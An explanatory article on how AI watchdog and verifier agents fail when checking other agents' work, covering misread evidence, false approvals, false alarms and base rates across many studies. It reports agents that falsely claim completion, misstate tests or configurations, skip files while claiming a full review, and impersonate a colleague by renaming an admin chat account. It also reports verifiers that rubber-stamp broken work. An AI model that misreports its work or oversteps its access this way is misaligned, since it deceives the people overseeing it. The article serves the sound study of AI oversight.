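# How watchdog and verifier agents fail: misread evidence, wrong approvals and needless interruptions

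## What watchdogs and verifiers do, and how their verdicts can be wrong

Watchdog and verifier agents are AI models that check the work of other AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things like search and edit files, run commands and send e-mails. The agent that does the task is the worker. A watchdog observes the worker during the run and may warn, block or redirect it. A verifier judges the finished work and approves or rejects it. The term "reviewer" covers both. People who supervise agents divide the work in much the same way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that real-time monitoring and after-the-fact review were separate kinds of work with different aims.

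Teams hand this work to agents mainly because code now arrives faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which others can inspect before anyone merges it.) By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests there were labeled as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer had doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so the study is evidence of strained review but not of worse code. Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, gives the same reason for its reviewing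 agents and reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year.

People disagree about how much code review to hand over to agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues for agents reviewing agents, with people stepping in only when a reviewer flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a reviewer that handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. They still warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

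### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent, the worker, to make shipping free on orders of €100 or more. The worker finds the function that computes shipping, adds the condition and runs the tests. One test fails because it compares the totals of some sample orders with a stored file of earlier totals, and the larger orders are now cheaper by the price of shipping. The worker decides to regenerate the file.

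The watchdog has seen every command so far and must now decide whether to interrupt. An agent that overwrites the expected results of a failing test may be hiding a bug, but here the totals were supposed to change, so the edit is legitimate. If the watchdog stays silent, the worker adds a test for a €120 order, reports that the task is complete and opens a pull request.

The verifier now has the request, the list of changed lines and a set of passing tests. It approves the change, and the developer merges it.

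The new condition has a bug. The shop's terms base free shipping on what the customer pays, but the condition uses the total before discount codes. A €110 order with a 20% discount therefore ships free, even though the customer pays only €88.

The contract is what the work must do, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. In this task it includes the discount rule, which is missing from the request. The baseline is the record of earlier behaviour that a reviewer compares new work with, which here is the file of old totals. An oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right, such as a test, a reference answer, a specification or a judge. The worker's own test is an oracle too, but a weak one because it includes no discount codes. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but here the test can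 pass even if the code gets discounts wrong.

### The five steps of a review

Any review, whether of a run or a finished change, has five steps: gather evidence, choose the standard, judge, act on the judgement, and decide when to look again.

A verifier can fail at the first step by misreading the evidence. It might read test results that predate the worker's last edit, or a log that stops just above the failing line. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates the health of the checking machinery (whether it ran properly and on this version of the work) from the adequacy of the oracle (whether it can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable). Even excellent tests don't help if they ran on an old version of the code. The worker's own account is also weak evidence. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the agent acknowledged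 no obstacle in 61 of 64 false claims of completion.

A reviewer with good evidence can still apply the wrong standard. A verifier that judges the shipping change by the old totals rejects something the developer asked for, and one that judges it by the literal request approves the discount bug. An experiment in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) supports treating evidence and standard as separate steps. Verifiers there judged 46 false answers that agents had written after a formatting program described their tools' output in misleading words. Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct, instead of whether it was supported, did not reduce the number they accepted. Supplying the missing facts helped partly. When verifiers were given the facts and also asked about correctness, they rejected all 46. The answers were a selected set, so this result doesn't estimate how well verifiers do in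 general, but it shows that fixing one step can leave a fault in the other.

A verifier can have a clear standard and relevant evidence and still misjudge the work. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a system in which one agent built web applications and another evaluated them. Before each stage, the two agreed in writing on what "done" would mean, in one case with 27 criteria, and the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. This is based on one engineer's reading of the logs, and the account doesn't say how often it happened.

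A verdict changes nothing until it is acted on, so choosing the action is a separate step. A verifier can comment, send the work back or block the merge. A watchdog can add a warning to what the worker reads, undo its last action or stop the run. Either can intervene too weakly or too strongly. Anthropic's code reviewer leaves comments and a person decides on approval, so a bug that it finds can still reach users if that person skims the comments. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) ranks checks that block the work above those that only advise, which seems right for a reviewer whose verdicts are good. But a block can also do damage. If the watchdog in the shop forbids the worker to change the file of old totals and gives no reason, the worker may undo the new shipping rule to make the test pass.

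Finally, the reviewer or the system around it has to decide when to look again, and it can choose the wrong time. Event-driven review starts at a defined event, such as a commit, a failed tool call or a claim of completion. Live review follows the run continuously or at short intervals. If a verifier approves a pull request and doesn't check again after the worker pushes another edit, the developer merges a version the verifier never approved. A watchdog that checks every step will often see work that is broken because it is unfinished.

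### Verdict against truth

A verifier's verdict and the actual state of the work combine in four ways.

| | The work is sound | The work is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier approves** | correct approval | false approval |
| **Verifier rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false approval accepts work that is wrong, as with the shipping change, and a false rejection refuses finished work that is correct. The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided because papers use it in opposite ways. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a false positive is a false rejection, because the verifier is looking for unmet criteria. *VerifierBench* (2026) treats correct cases as positive, so a false positive there would be a false approval.

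The two errors also do different harm when a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards in training. A false approval can reinforce bad work, while a false rejection withholds credit from good work and may slow learning. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* makes this argument without measuring either effect. The two error rates can also differ. The verifiers in *TeamBench* (2026) approved 49.4% of the failing work they saw and rejected 6.6% of the valid work.

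To find out which cell a verdict belongs in, someone can re-examine the finished work, since it no longer changes. An expert can read it, or a stricter test can run on it. In the shop, a single order of €110 with a discount code is enough to show whether the verdict was right. Each check is only as reliable as the oracle used to judge correctness.

A watchdog's mistakes are harder to identify because we don't see how the run would have gone without the intervention. A false alarm is a warning or intervention during a run that would have succeeded without it. Suppose the watchdog blocks the worker from regenerating the file and the run then fails. The watchdog may have caused a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, which is called a disruption, or the run may have been going to fail anyway. If the run succeeds after the intervention, the watchdog may have saved it, which is called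 a recovery, or merely interrupted it.

It is easier to tell whether an alarm was false when the alarm has no effect on the run. The monitor in *CURA* only reads, and its alarm threshold is set from runs that had already succeeded, so a false alarm there is an alarm on a successful run. Once an alarm stops or redirects the worker, no one can see how the run would have ended without it, and that outcome has to be recreated. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with and without a critic model, then counted recoveries, where a failure became a success with the critic, and disruptions, where a success became a failure. Whether the critic helps on balance depends on both rates and on how often the worker fails alone. But agents do not behave identically twice, so some tasks will switch between success and failure by chance.

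Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this luck in *ReplayRCA*. Their workers handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated retailer whose state the experimenters can restore exactly. A supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one of them, without knowing how the run ends. The worker then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, and the difference in success rate between the two sets is the effect of the intervention. Without the second set, an evaluation would credit the supervisor with successes that would have happened anyway. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the worker's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

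The comparison can also show that a proposed change does harm. In one failed run, a model that had read the whole record proposed a different refund amount at step 42. All five continuations with the new amount failed, while three of five with the original amount succeeded. Without the comparison, the proposal would have looked harmless, because the run had already failed with the original amount.

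The test of false alarms used 25 runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when replayed, so "would have succeeded" means "very probably would have". Five supervisors each intervened in between 1 and 8 of these runs. The interventions did almost no damage, because the worker usually went on to finish the task. False alarms and disruptions should therefore be counted separately. *RESCUE* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. It restores the state at which a monitor raised its alarm and tries each available intervention from there. An alarm can correctly predict failure and still be useless if no intervention would help at that point.

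### How the base rate changes the meaning of a verdict

To judge how far to trust a particular verdict, a team needs to know both the reviewer's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of submissions that are broken.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are broken. It catches 80 of the broken ones and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 sound ones. It approves 830 submissions, 20 of them broken, so about 2.4% of approved work is faulty. It rejects 170, 90 of them sound, so 53% of its rejections are wrong, even though it judges 90% of sound work and 80% of broken work correctly.

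If half of 1,000 submissions are broken, the same reviewer catches 400 of the 500 broken ones and wrongly rejects 50 of the 500 sound ones. Of the work it approves, 18% is broken, while only 11% of its rejections are mistaken. If only 20 of the 1,000 submissions are broken, nearly all of its approvals are right, but most of its rejections are wrong.

| Broken, of 1,000 | Approved | Of these, broken | Rejected | Of these, sound |
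|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 886 | 4 (0.5%) | 114 | 98 (86%) |
| 100 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) | 170 | 90 (53%) |
| 500 | 550 | 100 (18%) | 450 | 50 (11%) |

If a share b of the work is broken, and the reviewer rejects a share c of the broken work and a share f of the sound work, then the share of rejections that are mistaken is (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bc). The share of approvals that go to broken work is b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

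Real reviewers show the same effect. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested models that check scientific papers for invented citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of valid references, but if 2% of references are faulty, which they consider realistic for a conference, only about 16% of its flags would be right. The verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) checked work with far more errors, as agents had got 137 of 229 retail tasks wrong. It rejected 83 of those and 16 of the 92 correct ones, so 84% of its rejections were justified, but 54 of the 130 results it let through were wrong. If the same verifier checked a worker that fails one time in ten, with its error rates unchanged, about 72% of its rejections would be mistaken.

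Whether such figures are acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected saving from a correct finding against both the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. In the example with 100 broken submissions, ignoring the cost of checking, the rejections are worthwhile as long as catching a broken change saves more than 90/80, or about 1.1, times what a false rejection costs. With 20 broken submissions, catching one must save more than about 6 times that cost.

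The arithmetic assumes that error rates stay the same when the base rate changes. They may not, because a better worker makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks. In *VerifierBench*, where models wrote programs to check agents' results, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every submission for their task. A false-rejection rate of 10% can therefore describe a reviewer that is slightly unreliable on every task, or one that works well on nine tasks and rejects everything on the tenth.

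## How a reviewer misreads the evidence

A reviewer usually works from the changed lines, test output, logs and the worker's own summary, and sometimes from the files, accounts or messages that the worker changed. Each of these records leaves something out. A reviewer goes wrong when it fills the gap with a guess, which can happen even when every record is accurate.

### What each record leaves out

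A list of changed lines shows what the worker edited, but not the code that those lines call. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework for Python. Two patches (sets of changes to the code) were meant to fix how Django prints two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. The first passes the year to a function called `format` and keeps the last two characters of the result. The second divides the year by 100 and prints the remainder. The first patch fails because Django's date-formatting module defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number. A model that compared the patches assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, although the module's definition was in the repository. It therefore concluded that both patches turn the year 476 into "76" and are equivalent.

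Reviewers also skip whole files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files. A report of no problems can therefore come from a reviewer that didn't read every file.

Test output misleads when a test passes without exercising what it is meant to check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make an experiment pipeline cheaper and then check that it could still reach an outside service. All four checks passed, and Codex reported that the service check had succeeded. But the checks only tested whether a response existed and had the right form. The pipeline had supplied a stored response without contacting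 the service, so Codex had counted an untested connection as a passed check.

The opposite mistake is to read "not tested" as "failed". The blog post *The Contract Discovery Bottleneck* relays a case from a reader whose test harness (the program that runs the tests) recorded a timeout as a failure. The timeout only showed that no result had arrived in the allotted time. A reviewer that can answer only "pass" or "fail" has to choose one in such cases, and either may be wrong. If a session ends without a readable verdict on a criterion, Gandalf, the verifier built for *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, records no verdict and tries that criterion again.

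Logs have a similar problem, because they often record that a step ran and not that it worked. A web service that returns the status code 200 has processed a request, but the intended effect may still be missing. Some agents that Wang and colleagues studied passed a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success. A reviewer that reads only the status would count the step as done. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, experimenters put faults into agents' tools. The agents pointed out explicit errors 91% of the time, but wrong values that looked plausible only 59% of the time.

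A verifier can also miss a failure because the log it receives is cut short. Suppose the online shop's test run prints 600 lines, but the tool that runs the tests passes on only the first 200. If the failure is on line 450, the verifier sees only passing tests. The closest measurement is from Sun and colleagues, who had models search code repositories for undocumented or altered behaviour. A program chose which parts of each file to show. Depending on the model and the test, 10% to 24% of the failures the researchers traced occurred because the model selected the right file but was not shown the relevant lines.

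The worker's summary is the easiest record to read and to mistake for a result. In another task that Sun and colleagues set, Codex had to compare a search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. A permission error stopped the parallel version of the program, so Codex switched to one that ran the problems in sequence. It reported that it had used the same configuration and random seed. The seed was the same, but the new version drew all its random numbers from one stream, while the baseline had a separate stream for each problem. A reviewer would have had to read the code to see that the comparison had changed.

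A claim can also come to sound more certain as agents summarize it for one another. Wang and colleagues describe a verifier that noted some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The next agent to read that report would see only the word "verified". This is one way a verdict can end up repeating the worker's claim.

The state of the environment doesn't show how it came about, so a reviewer can misread it even though it is what the work was supposed to change. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the worker had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The worker was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.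 A reviewer that inspected the chat at that point would find a user called Alex Turner and a message addressed to Alex, but neither would show that the worker had asked the right person.

Finally, a reviewer can observe something correctly and tie it to the wrong cause. Sun and colleagues had Codex compare two methods for training a classifier. The classifier trained with the first method got 205 of 240 validation examples right, and the one trained with the second got 215, so Codex recommended the second method. But Codex had tried only one setting for the first method, while it had tried different settings for the second over 167 training runs. The extra tuning may explain the higher score.

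People make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs from a public collection, all by Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by an orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the one that browsed the web. That agent may well have made a mistake, but correcting it would not have stopped the filter from ending the run.

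### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In these examples the missing fact was often available. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these, 88 came from teams of agents answering research questions: 29 from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles. The other seven came from various other systems. The researchers left out another seven records that were very long.

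Claude, a language model, coded the runs. For each run, a fresh instance read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the step at which the error entered, whether anything before the failure contradicted the error, and what the agents did with that evidence. Every answer that gave a step had to include a pointer to a place in the record so that a reader could check it.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in some agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe these 60 runs, 88% of the 68, as ones in which nobody acted on the evidence. Agents acted on it in seven runs, which still failed. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already in the record when the error entered, so a watchdog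 that checked that step against the earlier record could in principle have caught the error at once.

Some agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The plan changed the next action but left the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. A watchdog that says only "you are repeating yourself" may have the same effect, so it needs to identify the belief that the evidence contradicts.

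No person repeated Claude's coding, so nobody knows how far a human reader would agree with it. Human labels do mark the decisive mistake in each of the 88 research runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of those runs. This gives some support to Claude's coding of where errors began, but it doesn't test the judgement that evidence contradicted them, which the 72% depends on. Claude also knew that each run had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to see.

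The sample has no successful runs, so the study doesn't show how often a watchdog would raise false alarms. Successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict what the worker believes, such as an outdated web page or a failed first attempt. If they often do, a watchdog that raises an alarm at every contradiction will raise many false ones. The study also mostly concerns agents working in teams, so its 88% figure is not the error rate of a dedicated verifier.

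The study is more informative about what a verifier would have needed to read. Claude gave 44 of the runs the label "incorrect verification", meaning that something was checked and wrongly accepted. The label suggests a single problem, but the underlying errors had begun in five different ways:

| How the underlying error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information | 16 |
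| An agent made up a fact, a result or a check | 16 |
| The task was garbled as one agent passed it to another | 6 |
| An agent misread or dropped an observation | 4 |
| The original brief was defective | 2 |

Errors with different origins call for different evidence. To catch an invented fact, a verifier has to check where the fact came from. If the task changed during a handoff, the verifier has to go back to the user's request, because the work may correctly answer the wrong question. A verifier that reasons again from the same inputs can repeat the worker's wrong decision. Telling a verifier to "check more carefully" would help with few of these errors unless it also knew where to look.

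Wang and colleagues estimated from the records that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence would have found the error in 70 of the 95 runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a reviewer, and a reviewer given the evidence may ignore it, as the original agents did.

### How access to evidence changes the error rate

One possible remedy is to give the reviewer more to read. Ugare and Chandra tested this on 200 patches that a coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Half the patches were correct. A verifier compared each one with a known correct patch and predicted whether the two would produce the same test results. It could read the tests but not run them.

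In the simplest version, the verifier saw the bug report and the two patches and answered in a single call. A second version also gave it the full contents of every file the patches changed. In the third, the verifier could explore the whole repository, following function calls and opening other files. A fourth combined this exploration with "semi-formal reasoning", which requires the verifier to fill in a template before it answers.

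| What the verifier had | Correct, Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report and patches, one call | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| The same, with full contents of changed files | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| Exploration of the repository | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Exploration with the semi-formal template | 93.0% | 91.5% |

More access barely helped Opus, which got 28 patches wrong with minimal access and 26 when it could explore everything, a difference that could easily be chance. Sonnet, the weaker model, improved from 40 errors to 31. For comparison, a program that only measured the textual similarity of the two patches reached 73% accuracy, with a cut-off chosen to do best on these same patches.

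Access made a much larger difference when the patch or document under review did not contain the answer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* compares four verifiers that judge work against lists of criteria, and scores them against human judgements. It uses two sets of 24 tasks. In one, the worker produces spreadsheets and slides for investment banking. In the other, the worker acts as a personal assistant that sends messages and makes bookings. In the comparison below, all four verifiers used the same language model but read different material.

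| Verifier | What it reads | Error, banking | Error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens the files and queries the environment itself | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the run, including tool calls, but not the finished files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | A text snapshot of what changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

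On the banking tasks, reading the snapshot was nearly as good as inspecting the environment, presumably because converting a document to text preserves most of what matters. On the assistant tasks, the snapshot verifier made about four times as many errors as Gandalf, and nearly all of them were wrong rejections. Of the 160 criteria that people judged met, it rejected about 80 in an average pass, compared with about 6 for Gandalf. It was better at catching unmet criteria, wrongly accepting about 6 of 236, compared with Gandalf's 15. This pattern would make sense if the verifier assumed, for example, that a message had not been sent because the snapshot didn't show it, although the paper does not examine the errors individually.

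A verifier doesn't always need to inspect the environment. AutoRubric never opened the finished files and still did well on the assistant tasks, at $1.43 a pass against $7.68 for Gandalf. The record of tool calls is good evidence of whether a message was sent. It is weaker evidence of how a finished banking document looks. AutoRubric's error rate was 17.0% on questions about appearance, compared with 5.9% on whether a particular number was right. The worker's commands show the number being written, but no single command shows the layout of the page.

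Some questions remained hard regardless of what the verifier could read. When a criterion required tracing a value from one part of the banking files to another, the verifiers' error rates ranged from 14.1% to 28.8%, and Gandalf's was not the lowest. Giving Gandalf extra tools to look up market data and company filings had no measurable effect on its accuracy. The worker had often already saved that data in its files, so the tools may have provided little new information.

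The four verifiers differ in their instructions and methods as well as in what they read, so it isn't certain from any of these numbers that access caused the gap. The assistant tasks are also not public, so others can't repeat that half of the test.

A verifier with access to the environment can also damage the evidence. If it sends a test message or saves a spreadsheet, it is no longer judging what the worker left behind. Gandalf therefore works on a temporary copy of the files, and its tools cannot change the worker's data.

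### Making the reviewer show what it read

In the patch experiment, the largest improvement came from changing what the verifier had to write. The semi-formal template that Ugare and Chandra used starts by defining two patches as equivalent if every test gives the same result for both. The verifier then has to state which files each patch changes and how, and what the relevant tests check. For each test, it must complete the sentence "with patch 1, this test will pass (or fail) because...", giving the path the program takes through the code. It does the same for patch 2. Before writing its conclusion, it has to compare the results and, if it thinks the patches differ, name a test that shows the difference.

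This discourages guessing because a guess leaves a visible gap in the form. In the Django case, the verifier could not explain why the test would pass without knowing what `format` did, so it searched for the definition and found that the function was not Python's built-in one.

With the template, Opus made 14 errors on the 200 patches instead of 26, and Sonnet made 17 instead of 31. The verifiers took about twice as many steps. In a second experiment, Opus judged 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra had selected to be difficult, many of which looked alike but behaved differently. With the template, Opus called 7% of the equivalent pairs different, down from 22%, but it still called 17% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent, down from 21%. If one patch in each pair is a correct reference, the first error is a false rejection and the second is a false approval. So the template mostly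 prevented false rejections, and it will probably help less if a team's main worry is approving broken code.

Ugare and Chandra examined the errors that Opus still made on the 200 patches and found three main kinds. Sometimes Opus assumed what a function would do, although it had been told to follow the code all the way. Sometimes the code belonged to an outside library whose source wasn't available, so Opus guessed from the function's name. And sometimes it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't affect any test. The template can't prevent that last error, since Opus had the right evidence and had written it down. Anthropic's evaluator of web applications had failed in much the same way when it found real bugs and then convinced itself to approve the applications anyway.

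A completed form can also make a wrong answer look more convincing. On one question about a Python program, a model traced five functions in detail and described a problem with an unusual input, but it had missed code further along that already handled that input. The template raised Opus from 78.3% to 87.0% on a small set of questions about code, but left Sonnet almost unchanged, at 84.2% and 84.8%. On the 200 patches, the verifier had a correct patch to compare with, which a verifier of new work usually lacks, so accuracy on new work may be well below 93%.

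Sun and colleagues put a similar requirement into the worker's routine. Their system prompts Codex to review its own work after it reads a plan it is about to carry out, and again before it ends its response. In the first review, Codex looks for choices that the plan leaves open. Before ending its response, it considers whether a change needs further checks or the user's approval if something went wrong or it departed from the plan. It also checks whether the evidence supports its conclusion if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. For both of these later reviews, Codex has to inspect the relevant code and records before it can enter a finding, and can't rely on a passing command or a summary alone.

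A separate program gathers the evidence. It groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, or each operation in the code with its conditions and results. It links every item to its source. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it does not add another model's interpretation to the record.

The researchers tried this on five tasks based on problems reported in real projects, including the three Codex cases above. They ran each task once with the review system and once without. Codex raised the important issue for the user to check in all five tasks with the system, and in none without it. With the system, for example, it found the stored response and reported that it had not tested the live service. But one run of each task per condition is very little evidence. All five tasks also contained a problem, so they don't show whether the system would object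 needlessly to sound work.

In a larger test, three models each judged 300 cases twice, once from the raw material and once from the organised evidence. Half of the cases contained a decision that the user ought to check. The cases fell into three groups of 100: requirements missing from a specification, code that departed from its specification, and real conversations between users and coding agents. The organised evidence increased detection in all nine combinations of model and group, by 2 to 12 percentage points, and reduced false alarms in eight. On the conversations, GLM-5.3's detection rate rose from 46% to 54%, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the conversations that needed attention but also flagged 84% of those that didn't, so its warnings were little help in telling them apart.

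Organising the evidence seems to help most when there is a lot of it. In their main tests on conversations, Sun and colleagues measured how often three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence. Given the raw record, the models did so for 67% of conversations in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. Long conversations may be harder for other reasons too, but organising the record raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

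Even then, most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement. In the tests on code, the model had the relevant evidence in 69% to 81% of the failures that the researchers traced. In the tests on conversations, it always had the evidence, which is less surprising because it received the whole history. Showing the models every relevant line would therefore have prevented at most about 19% to 31% of the failures on code, and probably fewer, since a model that sees the right line can still misjudge it.

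## Approving work that is subtly broken

The verifiers in *TeamBench* approved about half of the broken work they saw, even though they had the requirements and the code. Whether another team should expect a similar rate depends on what those verifiers could do, which models filled the role, and how one counts runs that ended without a verdict.

### How TeamBench measured false approvals

TeamBench splits each task among three agents. The planner reads the full requirements but can't change the code. The executor, the worker here, edits the code and runs commands, but it gets only a short brief and what the planner tells it. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's logs, then writes a verdict of pass or fail. It can send feedback to the executor, but it can't edit the code or run tests.

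Many systems define agents' roles only through instructions, which a model can ignore. TeamBench runs each agent in its own container (an isolated environment), and the operating system blocks any action the agent's role doesn't allow. The verifier therefore can't finish the job itself and then approve its own work.

After each run, a fixed script grades the work and passes it only if it meets every check. The researchers tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, running each three times on each of 25 tasks, for a total of 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 had both a verdict and a grade to compare.

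| Verifier | Broken work it approved | Sound work it rejected | Its approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 98 of 238 (41%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) | 70 of 157 (45%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) | 117 of 274 (43%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) | 285 of 669 (43%) |

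All three models erred mainly by approving flawed work, and each rejected less than 19% of the sound work. Gemini was the most lenient, yet it had the highest share of correct approvals because 43% of the work it judged was sound, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini. If 25% of the work each model judged had been sound, and their error rates had stayed the same, about 47% of GPT-5.4 Mini's approvals would have been correct, 36% of Haiku's and 26% of Gemini's. Gemini's approvals would then have been barely more accurate than approving everything unread, which would have been correct 25% of the time.

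The other 942 runs had no verdict, because the run timed out, the verifier never took its turn or the test program hit an error. Counting them all as rejections of broken work lowers the false-approval rate to 384 of 1,720, or 22.3%. That is the lowest rate the data allow, since some of those runs may have produced sound work. This rate is useful to a team that merges nothing without an explicit approval and wants to know how much broken work gets through, since a missing verdict also keeps broken work out. Runs without a verdict don't help a team judge how far to trust an approval it already has, but they do matter for the verifier's overall reliability, since it delivered a correct verdict in only 679 of the 2,025 runs.

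Some of the false approvals may be grader errors. To check, the researchers audited the 90 tasks in their public ranking and kept the 57 for which they had evidence that some correct solution passes the grader and that the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. Where they could, they also planted small faults in working code to test whether the grader would reject it. On runs that used the audited tasks, verifiers approved 38.7% of the failing work, compared with 49.4% before, which suggests that faulty tasks may account for part of the higher figure. No expert reviewed the tasks one by one, so the 38.7% may also include some grader errors.

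These rates don't carry over directly to the best reviewers of late 2026. The verifiers were small, cheap models that couldn't run anything, so they had to rely on the executor's logs. A larger model with access to the tests might do much better.

People didn't do obviously better under the same rules. In 11 sessions where three people took the three roles, the human verifier approved the work every time. None of it passed the full grader, although the median session met 83% of the checks and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce one part of the grading. In another 17 sessions, a person worked with two agents and approved the result in 16, usually within a few minutes, but the work passed the grader in only four. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that some of the leniency comes from the set-up, which gives a reviewer nearly finished work, a plausible account of it and no easy way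 to test it.

### What the verifiers did instead of checking

The researchers read the 384 false approvals and found three recurring patterns, though they don't report how common each was. In an "optimistic" verdict, the verifier approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence, which Haiku did most often. In an "echo" verdict, which Gemini was the most prone to, it repeated the executor's claim that the task was complete without comparing the work with the requirements. In the third, the verifier tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

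An echo verdict looks like a second opinion but adds no information. If the worker in the online shop reports that orders over €100 now ship free and all tests pass, an echoing verifier will correctly confirm both statements but miss the discount bug. To find the bug, it would have to check the shop's terms and work through an order with a discount code.

A verifier that rewrites the code creates a different problem, because no one independent has checked the final version. In a separate experiment, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only instructions kept the roles apart, and 72 times when the operating system enforced them. The teams passed 42.7% of their tasks with instructions alone and 40.5% with enforcement, a difference that could easily be chance. Anyone tracking only the pass rate would therefore not notice that a verifier was editing the code instead of checking it.

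The researchers also ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role and found that removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The score is the share of the grader's checks that the work met. A verifier that approved everything would have left the score unchanged, so the verifier's feedback presumably lowered it. In one task, based on a bug in Django, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the executor overdid it and broke a test that had passed before.

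This is weak evidence against verifiers in general, because Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three at the job. The researchers also ran 13 models on the 90 ranking tasks, with each model filling every role in its own team. Seven passed more tasks with a verifier than without, five passed fewer, and one passed the same number. Gemini-3 Flash again did slightly worse with a verifier. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, passed 37.8% of tasks with a verifier and 33.3% without, a difference of only four tasks.

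### What an approval is worth

Suppose a worker gets 25% of its tasks right, and a verifier approves 49.4% of broken work and rejects 19% of sound work. The 19% is a pessimistic choice, since it is the highest rate at which any of the three TeamBench models rejected sound work. Out of 1,000 submissions, the verifier approves about 203 of the 250 sound ones and about 371 of the 750 broken ones. Roughly 35% of the approximately 573 submissions it approves are sound.

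The verifier's approval raises the team's confidence in a piece of work from 25% to 35%. With TeamBench's overall false-rejection rate of 6.6%, it would rise to only 39%. The verifier's rejections are far more informative, since 89% of them are justified (about 380 broken submissions and 48 sound ones).

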